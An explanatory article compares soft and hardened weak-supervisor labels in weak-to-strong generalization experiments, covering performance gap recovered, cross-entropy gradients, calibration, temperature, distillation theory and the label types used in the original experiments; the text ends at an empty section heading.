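# Soft and hardened labels from weak supervisors in weak-to-strong generalization experiments

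## How a weak model is used to train a strong one

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained only on labels predicted by a less capable model, becomes more accurate than that model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the term and the experiment. The work was motivated by AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training reinforces what they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, human raters may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run, which would make their ratings unreliable training data.

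Researchers cannot easily study that situation directly, because they would need a model more capable than its human raters and a way to find the correct answers to questions the raters got wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogy in which a small language model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system. The experimenters already have the correct answers to the task, so they can withhold them during training and use them afterwards to measure how well the large model performs.

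### Three models and two halves of a dataset

The procedure starts from pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a very large corpus but have not been trained on the task in question. Finetuning is the further, much shorter training that adapts such a model to a task. For science questions with several candidate answers, for example, Burns and colleagues turned each question into yes-or-no items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and then divided the items into two halves. Items that shared a question always went into the same half, which kept the small model from labeling questions it had already trained on.

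Finetuning the small model on the first half with correct labels produces the weak supervisor, which is competent at the task but far from perfect. The supervisor then predicts an answer for every item in the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels.

The experimenters then finetune the strong student, a large pretrained model, on the second half of the data using only the weak labels. The method is called naive finetuning when it uses an ordinary loss function and no other techniques. In the language experiments, they also use the weak labels to decide when to stop training, by measuring the student's accuracy against those labels on held-out items.

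Finally, researchers finetune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at this task under good supervision. Researchers then test all three models on the same items and score their outputs against the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues ran this procedure with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They checked results against correct labels while developing their methods, which could have made the methods look better than they are, but they kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

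### Soft labels, hardened labels and cross-entropy

For a yes-or-no item, a classifier outputs a probability, say 0.7 that the candidate answer is correct. The experimenter can give the student that probability, called a soft label, or apply a threshold, normally 0.5, and give the student a plain "yes", called a hardened label. With more than two classes, a soft label is the full list of class probabilities, and hardening keeps only the most probable class.

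Training on another model's probabilities predates the weak-to-strong experiment. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the class probabilities of a large model as "soft targets" for a small one, a technique called distillation. The large model was the better of the two, so the small one was meant to copy it as closely as it could. In the weak-to-strong experiment the teacher is the smaller, weaker model, so a student that copied it closely would also copy its errors.

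Both kinds of label enter training through cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classification. Write y for the label (the probability of "yes" that the student is trained toward) and q for the student's own probability of "yes". For one item the loss is

CE(y, q) = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

and training adjusts the student to make the average loss small. With a soft label of 0.7, a student that outputs 0.7 has a loss of about 0.61, while a student that outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.76. The minimum lies exactly at q = y. With a hardened label of 1 the second term vanishes, leaving −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. So the student's target is the supervisor's probability in one case and the supervisor's verdict in the other. In neither case does the correct answer appear anywhere in the formula.

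### Measuring how much of the gap the student closes

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare such experiments, since a student can only be expected to improve as far as its own ability allows. Burns and colleagues therefore defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

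One of their smaller experiments, on image classification, shows how PGR is calculated. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which gave the right class for 56.6% of test images from the ImageNet collection. The student was a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any class labels. The experimenters left this network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using 40,000 images that AlexNet had labeled. The student reached 64.2% on 10,000 further images. The same network with a classifier trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, which is 18.3 points above AlexNet. The student gained 7.6 of those points, so its PGR was 41.5%.

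The same experiment shows that PGR can be misleading on its own. A second DINO student, built on an older type of network, scored only 60.7%, but its PGR was about 58% because its ceiling was only 63.7%. Its PGR was higher than the first student's, even though it was less accurate. Because a low ceiling can produce a high PGR, comparisons between students of different sizes need to include their accuracies as well.

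PGR can also be negative, which means the student does worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures to label pictures corrupted in 19 ways. The naively finetuned student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions. In the original experiments, the supervisor's and the student's training data came from the same source, and that condition turns out to matter.

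### What naive finetuning achieved

The main experiments covered three families of tasks. The largest comprised 22 language datasets, including science questions, ethical judgments, commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis, converted to yes-or-no form and roughly balanced so that guessing scores about 50%. Burns and colleagues found that naive finetuning worked surprisingly well on these datasets. It recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is encouraging because it means that stronger students made better use of imperfect labels on these tasks.

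Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. The model received the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. The label was the supervisor's single most likely move. PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language result. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without finetuning.

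The third task was reward modeling for ChatGPT. A reward model scores responses to a user's request, and RLHF uses the scores to train the assistant. The models here saw two responses to the same conversation and predicted which one a human had preferred. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. This task is the closest of the three to how developers align models, so its poor result should probably count for more than its share of the datasets suggests.

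Later work supports the basic effect without removing the unevenness. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left any gap to measure. (Their default training used the auxiliary confidence loss rather than pure naive finetuning, though at this scale they found only weak evidence that it made a difference.)

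Preference data has remained difficult for standard methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that two team members spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI research agents then searched for new methods and reached 0.97 within five days, which shows that the gap on such data can be closed, at least for one pair of small models. But when the team applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

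### Why a perfect student would fail

It is not obvious why naive finetuning should work, because cross-entropy is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's labels, including the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that, given unlimited training data, a student that fits the weak labels should perfectly imitate the supervisor. It would then have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. As EleutherAI put it, weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student "not being too good at obtaining low predictive loss".

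To outperform its supervisor, a student must correct more errors than it introduces. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly. A student that disagrees with it corrects an error if the item is one of the 30 the supervisor got wrong, and makes a new one otherwise. If the student disagrees on 12 of the 30 and 4 of the 70, it scores 78. With a ceiling of 90, its PGR is 8/20, or 40%. If it instead disagrees on 4 of the 30 and 12 of the 70, it scores 62, below its supervisor.

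The students in the original experiments copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, and found it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. The copying also grew during training. On the reward modeling task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against correct answers often rose at first and then dropped before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added around 5 percentage points of PGR on that task and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels, which the student is supposed to be trained without.

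Larger students, however, copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them and were trained to do so in the same way. A natural explanation is that a large pretrained model learns the task more easily than it learns its supervisor's mistakes. On this view, which OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) sets out, the weak labels only need to indicate which of the strong model's existing abilities to use, and do not teach it a new skill.

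Experiments with artificial errors fit this explanation. Burns and colleagues built supervisors from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The student improved very little on these supervisors. They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. These errors followed no pattern, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's hardened label into the text of each question. Average PGR under naive finetuning fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

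Later theoretical work gives a similar account. Li and Cai (2026) write in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In their example, supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the large errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. Their results are for linear learners under squared loss and do not transfer directly to finetuned language models, but they show precisely why a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how good its student will be.

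If the outcome depends on which errors the student can easily copy, the form of the labels may matter too. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.55 to a wrong answer. A soft label keeps that number, so the student receives the supervisor's uncertainty along with its mistake, and also has a more detailed pattern to imitate. A hardened label changes the 0.55 to 1, which removes the uncertainty and leaves less detail to copy. It is not clear in advance which kind of label makes the student more likely to follow the supervisor where it is right and depart from it where it is wrong.

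## What a student learns from a probability and from a thresholded label

Training adjusts a student in many small steps. For each item, the gradient of the loss sets the size and direction of the step. This gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the student's output changes. A classifier computes a raw score z, called the logit, and converts it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to about 0.9 and a logit of −2.2 to about 0.1.

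Cross-entropy has a very simple gradient on the logit. The loss changes with q at the rate (q − y)/(q(1 − q)), and q changes with z at the rate q(1 − q). Multiplying the two gives

dCE/dz = q − y

To lower the loss, training moves the student's logit in proportion to y − q, where y is the label and q is the student's probability of "yes". The logit moves toward "yes" if y − q is positive and toward "no" if it is negative. Hardening changes only y, so any difference between the effects of soft and hardened labels must come from that change.

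### How hard each label pushes

If a student is undecided (q = 0.5), a soft label of 0.6 pushes it toward "yes" with a force of 0.1. A soft label of 0.9 pushes it with a force of 0.4, so the second item has four times the influence of the first. Hardening turns both labels into 1, so each pushes with a force of 0.5 and the two items have equal influence.

The table gives the push for students at three starting points. Positive numbers are pushes toward "yes".

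| Student's probability of "yes" | Soft label 0.6 | Soft label 0.9 | Either label after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.55 | +0.85 | +0.95 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) describes this weighting in distillation from teachers to students of the same size. An example on which the teacher has low confidence contributes less to training, much as if someone had weighted each example by importance in advance. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) adds that with only two classes, this rescaling is the main effect of using a teacher's probabilities. This applies to most weak-to-strong experiments, since they use yes-or-no items.

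The bottom row of the table doesn't fit the idea of a weight, though. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the student already gives it 0.95. The hardened label still pushes the student up with a force of 0.05, while the soft label of 0.6 pulls it down with a force of 0.35, seven times as strong. Tang and colleagues derived their weights on the assumption that the teacher is more confident than the student. When the student is more confident, a soft label limits its confidence to the teacher's level.

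Label smoothing, an older technique, also imposes a cap. It replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower value, typically 0.95 when there are two classes, to keep a model from becoming overconfident. Tang and colleagues describe distillation as an adaptive version of label smoothing, because the cap varies with the teacher's confidence in each item.

The cap does not reduce accuracy on a single item, because training lowers the student's probability only to 0.6 and the answer is still "yes". But the same parameters also produce the answers to other items, so lowering one probability can move others across the threshold. A strong student should often surpass a weak supervisor, so the cap will often apply.

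The top row shows the case that matters most for weak-to-strong generalization. If the right answer is "no" and the student gives "yes" only 0.05, the supervisor's label is a mistake and the student ought to ignore it. The soft label of 0.6 pushes toward the mistake with a force of 0.55 and the hardened one with 0.95. Softness reduces the damage without removing it. (The auxiliary confidence loss addresses this problem by changing the target itself.)

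### Averages and votes

So far, each item has had its own logit. In practice, a student's features limit which items it can treat differently. If it cannot tell a group of items apart, it must give them all the same probability q. Labels above q then push it up, and labels below q push it down. These pushes balance when the y − q terms sum to zero, which happens when q equals the average of the labels.

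With soft labels the student therefore learns the average of the supervisor's probabilities. With hardened labels it learns the share of items on which the supervisor's verdict was "yes", so the items in effect hold a vote. The two can give opposite answers:

| Supervisor's probabilities for three items | Average | Votes for "yes" | Answer from soft labels | Answer from hardened labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
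| 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | yes | no |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | no | yes |

In each row one confident label outweighs two hesitant ones under averaging and loses to them under voting.

A large language model can almost always tell two questions apart, but finetuning is short, and for much of it the model's predictions on items that share most of their features move together. A student that trains only a linear classifier, like the image models in the original experiments, has even less room to treat similar items differently. Partial averaging across similar items is probably common, and it lets the student correct isolated mistakes, because the right labels on similar items can outweigh a wrong one. How each label counts in this average depends on whether it is a probability or a thresholded label.

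### Whether the supervisor's confidence deserves its weight

The right answer in the table depends on what the supervisor's probabilities mean. If they are accurate, items labeled 0.9 are "yes" 90% of the time and items labeled 0.45 are "yes" 45% of the time. The first group then contains, on average, 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.8 true "yes" items out of three. A student that has to give one answer for the whole group should choose "yes", as the soft labels lead it to do.

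If the supervisor's verdicts are instead right 70% of the time whatever probability it gives, the verdicts of "yes", "no" and "no" on the first group imply an expected 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.3 true "yes" items. The better answer is then "no", which the hardened labels produce. In the second group, accurate probabilities imply 1.2 true "yes" items, but equally reliable verdicts imply 1.7, so the better answer becomes "yes", which the hardened labels again produce.

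Calibration matters when a student learns from probabilities. A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration is a property of a model on a set of items and can't be checked for one prediction. It is also separate from accuracy, since a supervisor that is right 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated while one that is right 95% of the time can be badly overconfident.

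Calibration alone doesn't give soft labels an advantage. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that a classifier can be trivially calibrated by always reporting a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and always gives 0.7 to the answer it favors, its soft labels are all 0.7 or 0.3. Their average over any group of items then falls on the same side of 0.5 as the majority of the hardened labels, so the student would reach the same answer from either kind of label. Soft labels can help only if the supervisor is more confident on the items it gets right than on the items it gets wrong.

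This effect can be large. Suppose a calibrated supervisor labels 200 items, with a confidence of 0.95 on half of them and 0.55 on the other half. It makes 5 errors in the first half and 45 in the second, so it is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the student starts at 0.5 on every item. Hardened labels push equally hard on every item, so 25% of the total push is toward wrong answers. Soft labels push with 0.45 on each item in the first half and 0.05 on each item in the second, so only 9% of the total push is toward wrong answers. The total push is half as large as with hardened labels, but a higher learning rate can make up for that.

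If confidence has no relation to correctness, with 25 errors in each half, the wrong share is 25% under both soft and hardened labels. If the supervisor makes 45 errors in the more confident half and 5 in the less confident half, the wrong share under soft labels rises to 41%. This could plausibly happen on items with a misleading cue that makes a weak model both confident and wrong. Hardened labels limit the damage in that case because they give a confident mistake no more weight than a less confident one.

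Ordinary distillation provides some evidence that the quality of a teacher's probabilities matters separately from its accuracy. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) compared standard image classifiers with Bayesian ones, which average predictions over many plausible parameter settings and are usually better calibrated. In one pairing, the standard teacher was 75.4% accurate and its student reached 69.4%. Converting that teacher into a Bayesian one lowered its accuracy to 74.8%, but its student reached 72.5%. A slightly less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better one to learn from, though the size of the gain probably won't carry over to weak-to-strong training, because the comparison used 100 image classes, a teacher stronger than the student, and a training recipe that could mix in correct labels.

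Soft labels also pass the supervisor's calibration on to the student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the calibration errors of the two models must converge as the student's probabilities approach the supervisor's. This helps the student only if the supervisor is well calibrated, and harms it otherwise. Hardened labels discard the supervisor's confidence. A student that fully learned the hardened labels of a supervisor with 70% accuracy would report near certainty on every item and be wrong on 30% of them.

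### Temperature and overconfident supervisors

Neural networks trained on labels of 0 or 1 tend to become overconfident. When the label is 1, the gradient on the logit is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network assigns to that label. This never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising the logit even after the network gets the answer right. Weak supervisors also learn from such labels, because experimenters finetune them on correct answers.

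The usual way to adjust confidence after training is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves it toward 0 or 1. In the yes-or-no case no temperature changes the verdict on any item, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign. It can still change what a student learns from a group of items. For the group with labels 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the results are:

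| Temperature applied to the supervisor | Labels the student receives | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.90, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.00, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Hardened | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

Somewhere between a temperature of 0.2 and 0.1, the average drops below 0.5 and the soft labels start to give the same answer as the vote. Hardening is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. The choice between the two label types therefore makes almost no difference when the supervisor is overconfident. If almost all its probabilities are above 0.99 or below 0.01, nearly every soft label pushes an undecided student by at least 0.49, compared with 0.5 for a hardened label.

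In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) showed how a supervisor's probabilities can become too extreme. They generated artificial data with known class probabilities and trained teachers of increasing size on 250 examples. The smaller teachers' outputs were closest to the true probabilities. The outputs of teachers with far more parameters than they needed were closer to sharpened versions, in which a true probability of 0.6 would become 0.88 or more. Such a teacher can still pick the right class very often, so its thresholded labels are useful even though its probabilities are not.

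In experiments on real images, Cotter and colleagues used these oversized teachers to label large sets of images the teachers had not seen, then trained students on both kinds of label. Hardened labels worked very well, but soft labels produced better students. An overconfident model's probabilities evidently still contain some useful information. Raising the temperature could give that information more influence on training, but choosing a temperature that restores calibration requires some items with known answers. The experiments have such items because the supervisor learned from correct labels, but people who supervise a superhuman system may not have them for the hardest questions.

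### What happens when the student copies everything

With unlimited data, the student is expected to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero, whether the labels are soft or hardened. If the student can represent the supervisor exactly, it can fit the logit for each item independently of the others. A soft label of 0.6 then moves the student's prediction to 0.6, while the hardened label moves it toward 1. Both students give the supervisor's answer, "yes", and differ only in how confident they are.

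Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from something that prevents full imitation. The cause could be limited data or a set of features that cannot reproduce the supervisor's pattern of errors. Cotter and colleagues similarly divide a distilled student's error into parts due to limited data, the student's limited capacity and the teacher's mistakes. Only the teacher's mistakes remain when data is unlimited and the student has enough capacity.

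A student that can imitate its weak supervisor does not always do so. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a mathematical model in which the student could represent the supervisor perfectly and trains on its hardened labels. In some settings, the student learns the task even though those labels are barely better than guesses, because the correct signal stands out more clearly in the student's features than the errors do.

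Early stopping also affects the two label types differently. A student matches a soft label of 0.6 at a logit of 0.41, where the gradient is zero, but no finite logit matches a hardened label, so the gradient persists for as long as training runs. The items that contribute most to it change during training. For example, suppose a student has come to give 0.95 to the correct answer on each of 100 items, while its supervisor is right on 70. Under hardened labels, the gradient with respect to the logit has magnitude 0.05 on each of the 70 correctly labeled items and 0.95 on each of the 30 mislabeled ones. About 89% of the total magnitude now comes from the supervisor's errors and moves the student toward them.

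Soft labels do not protect this student either. If the supervisor gives 0.7 to its favored answer on every item, the 70 correct labels pull the student's confidence down with a force of 0.25 each, and the 30 mistaken ones push it toward the wrong answer with a force of 0.65 each, so every item lowers its confidence in the correct answer. This may explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall during training when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. A comparison between label types can therefore depend on when training stops, since the student comes to imitate the supervisor at different speeds under the two kinds of label.

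### Hardened labels and labels drawn at random

The experimenter can also turn a probability into a single class by drawing the class at random instead of applying a threshold. A soft label of 0.6 then becomes "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. On any one item, this sampled label looks just like a hardened label, but the student learns something different from sampled labels.

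The average push from a sampled label is 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × (0 − q) = 0.6 − q, the same as the push from the soft label. A student trained on enough sampled labels therefore learns the supervisor's probabilities, or their average across a group of similar items. Hardening changes every 0.6 to 1, which shifts the probability that training moves the student toward.

Sampling adds noise, so with little data, sampled labels are an unreliable version of soft labels. A student that has already reached 0.6 is still pushed by +0.4 or −0.6 on each draw, and these pushes cancel only over many draws. For the group with probabilities 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, a single draw per item gives a majority for "yes" about 65% of the time, whereas soft labels always average to "yes" and hardened labels always give a majority for "no".

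The distinction is easy to miss because the word "sample" can describe both procedures. Burns and colleagues write that they sampled the chess labels from the weak model at temperature 0. At that setting the model always outputs its most probable move, so these are hardened labels.

Two results in the theory of distillation compare soft labels with ordinary labels that behave like random draws from the true class probabilities. The first, which is well known, is that training on the true probabilities gives a less variable objective. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this follows directly from a standard law about variance. Morad and colleagues extend the point to the training process. They find that both kinds of label lead to the same best model, but the student keeps fluctuating around it when trained on ordinary labels and settles when trained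 on true probabilities. The variance argument doesn't apply to hardened labels, which have no random element, but they may still put the student at a disadvantage because they train it toward a different target.

Morad and colleagues also consider a teacher whose probabilities are off by random amounts. Its soft labels are still better than ordinary labels when these errors are small, but not when the errors add more noise than drawing labels at random would. They assume that the errors average out to zero, but a weak supervisor's mistakes often follow a pattern that averaging does not remove, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

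### The argument from distillation

The traditional case for soft labels comes from distillation with a strong teacher. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot, and a student can learn from this how the classes relate. In one experiment, they removed every image of the digit 3 from a student's training set. After they adjusted a single parameter, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which images of other digits resembled a 3.

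Their speech recognition experiment showed how much data soft labels can save. A model trained on the full dataset with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of short audio segments correctly. With 3% of the data, the same kind of model reached 44.5% on ordinary labels before it began to overfit, and 57.0% on soft labels. However, the soft labels came from a model trained on the full dataset, so they contained information from the other 97% of it. The experiment compared a strong teacher's probabilities with ordinary labels, but not with hardened labels from the same teacher.

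Much of this argument does not apply to weak-to-strong training. Yes-or-no items have only one wrong answer, so a soft label cannot convey relations among wrong answers. The teacher is also the less capable model, a problem that Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) discuss in detail in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. A strong teacher shown a cat may give "tiger" a higher probability than "dog", which reflects a real similarity. A weak teacher's small probabilities are more likely to be noise, and ordinary cross-entropy trains the student to match them too.

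Their remedy keeps the soft labels and changes the loss. Up to a constant, cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's, which is large when the student assigns little probability to an answer that the supervisor considers plausible. Reversing the direction penalizes the student mainly for assigning probability to answers that the supervisor considers unlikely, so the student can concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions. In tests on two preference datasets with GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced more accurate students than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

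These datasets have only two classes, so noise among many wrong answers cannot explain the gains. The gradient may explain them instead. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student toward "yes" with a force of q(1 − q) × ln(y/(1 − y)), where q is the student's probability of "yes" and y is the supervisor's. The second factor grows with the supervisor's confidence, so confident labels still carry more weight. But the push never reverses when the student becomes more confident than the supervisor, so the supervisor's confidence no longer caps the student's. The first factor is close to zero whenever the student is confident in either direction. For a student at 0.05 and a label of 0.6, the push is about 0.02, compared with 0.55 under ordinary cross-entropy and 0.95 after hardening the label. Reverse cross-entropy therefore has little effect on a student that is already confident, which helps if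 the student is right.

The method relies even more on the supervisor's confidence than ordinary soft labels do. When the student's own probability is 0.5, a label of 0.99 counts about 5 times as much as a label of 0.6 under ordinary cross-entropy and about 11 times as much under reversed cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed losses may amplify extreme noise and that they tested only small models on two datasets. A confidently wrong supervisor would do more harm under the reversed loss than under ordinary cross-entropy with either soft or hardened labels.

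## Which label types the experiments used and how they compare

The original weak-to-strong experiments used soft labels for some tasks and hardened labels for others. Later work has mostly varied other things, such as the loss or the choice of training items, so there is little direct evidence on how the two label types compare.

### Labels in the original experiments

For the 22 language datasets, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that normally predicts the next word with a two-output classifier. The student trained on soft labels, which were the class probabilities from the supervisor's classifier.

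Reward modeling also used soft labels. Each model reads the two responses separately and gives each a score. The sigmoid function, which also converts a logit into a probability, then turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the second response is better. If the supervisor scores the second response at 1.2 and the first at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the label is 0.69. The supervisor produced these probabilities even though it was trained on human comparisons that recorded only which response each person picked.

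In the chess experiments, the supervisor generated a move as text, and the label was its most likely move. The student therefore received the same target whether the supervisor gave that move slightly or much more probability than the alternatives.

The artificial supervisors built from a subset of the student's features also produced hardened labels. Both the supervisor and the student were linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal features of a fixed language model. Burns and colleagues fitted them with the logistic regression routine in the scikit-learn library, which accepts class labels but not probabilities, so they may have hardened the labels for convenience.

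| Experiment | Training target | Label type | Passes through the data | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Supervisor's class probabilities | Soft | 2 | Yes, using weak labels |
| Reward modeling | Sigmoid of the score difference | Soft | 1 | No |
| Chess puzzles | Supervisor's most likely move | Hardened | 5 | No |
| Artificial supervisors (linear probes) | Supervisor's class | Hardened | Fitted by scikit-learn | No |

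The paper does not give the label type for the ImageNet experiment, in which AlexNet supervised a linear classifier. The code that Burns and colleagues released for the experiment trains the classifier on AlexNet's class probabilities.

Burns and colleagues' released code for language tasks also uses soft labels. It saves both the supervisor's probabilities and its predicted labels, but trains only on the probabilities. No setting switches to hardened labels, though changing about one line of code would. Researchers who run the code unchanged are therefore training on soft labels, whether or not they report it. The default loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and training always runs for the full two passes, without the early stopping used in the original language experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that the settings do not exactly match the paper's.

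### Why these results do not compare label types

The experiments used soft labels for language tasks and reward modeling, and hardened labels for chess. The results don't show how the two label types compare, because PGR varied widely within each type, so something other than label type clearly has a large effect. With soft labels, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students on language tasks, but usually only about 10% on reward modeling. With hardened labels, it ranged from close to zero for the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

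The settings differ in many ways besides label type that could affect the results. Language items have two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time, while a chess student has to write out one move among dozens. The chess students went through their data five times and the reward models once, and students increasingly copy their supervisor's errors as training goes on. Only the language students stopped early, at a point chosen using the weak labels. Stopping at the best point instead would have raised PGR by about 10 percentage points on those tasks, and an effect of label type could easily be smaller than that.

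The language experiments used both soft and hardened labels. Students trained on the weak supervisor's probabilities, but the early stopping rule measured their accuracy against the weak labels, which requires a single answer for each item.

Results can differ considerably between runs of nominally the same experiment. In the paper, the more accurate ImageNet student had a PGR of 41.5%. With the released code, Burns and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.6% and a ceiling of 74.0% for the same student, which is a PGR of about 57%. They attribute possible discrepancies to randomness. A different label type in the original run could also have contributed, since the paper doesn't specify which type that run used.

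A similar problem affects one of Burns and colleagues' tests of error patterns, which compared a real supervisor's labels with artificial ones of equal accuracy. They made the artificial labels by flipping correct answers, for example on the longest items. These labels were all 0 or 1, whereas the real supervisor's were probabilities, as in the main experiments. The label format could therefore explain part of any difference in results between the real and artificial labels, though not differences among the artificial labels, which must come from which items were wrong.

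### Near-comparisons in classification

A direct comparison would require training the same student on the same items twice, once on the supervisor's probabilities and once on the hardened labels derived from them. Burns and colleagues don't report this comparison. Neither do Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Vision Superalignment*, although they ran many weak-to-strong experiments on images.

In one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues trained students only on a weaker network's soft predictions for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Across five pairs of networks, ordinary distillation closed 48% to 84% of the gap between the weaker network and the same student trained on correct labels. The lowest figure came from the pair with the largest gap. These results show that soft labels can work well on images, but the experiments included no student trained on hardened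 labels for comparison.

The closest they came to comparing soft and hardened labels directly was a test in which they varied the temperature from 0.1 to 8. At 0.1 most soft labels are nearly hardened, so a large effect of label type might have shown up as a large change in accuracy. Accuracy varied less than it did when they changed the mixing weight of the auxiliary confidence loss. However, the temperature also affected how much the student relied on its own predictions, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

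Soft and hard labels have been compared directly in the related field of self-training, where a teacher model labels new data and a student model, often of similar or larger size, learns from those labels. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) found that, in some cases, soft labels worked better than hard ones for images unlike the original training data. Burns and colleagues point out that those students started without pretraining and had correct labels for part of their data. The correct labels would fix some of the teacher's mistakes, so the finding may not hold for a student that has only weak labels.

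Comparisons across papers are also unreliable because the loss matters. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reports that reverse KL divergence and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) consistently beat cross-entropy under weak supervision. Some losses cannot use fully hardened labels. Reverse KL includes the logarithm of the supervisor's probability for each class, and that logarithm is negative infinity when a hardened label sets the probability to zero, so anyone using hardened labels would first have to soften them slightly.

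Training on hardened labels from several supervisors can also be equivalent to training on a soft label. If five supervisors label an item and three choose "yes", averaging the cross-entropy losses for their five hardened labels produces the same gradient as a single soft label of 0.6, the fraction who chose "yes".

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of combining supervisors on science questions. One averaged the losses. The other trained the student on a probability from FlyingSquid, a statistical method that estimates each supervisor's reliability from their patterns of agreement. Without the auxiliary confidence loss, averaging reached 81.6% accuracy and FlyingSquid 80.9% with three supervisors, and both reached 83.2% with five. The more carefully constructed probability made little difference here, but both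 methods already carried information about how much the supervisors disagreed.

### Labels for generated text

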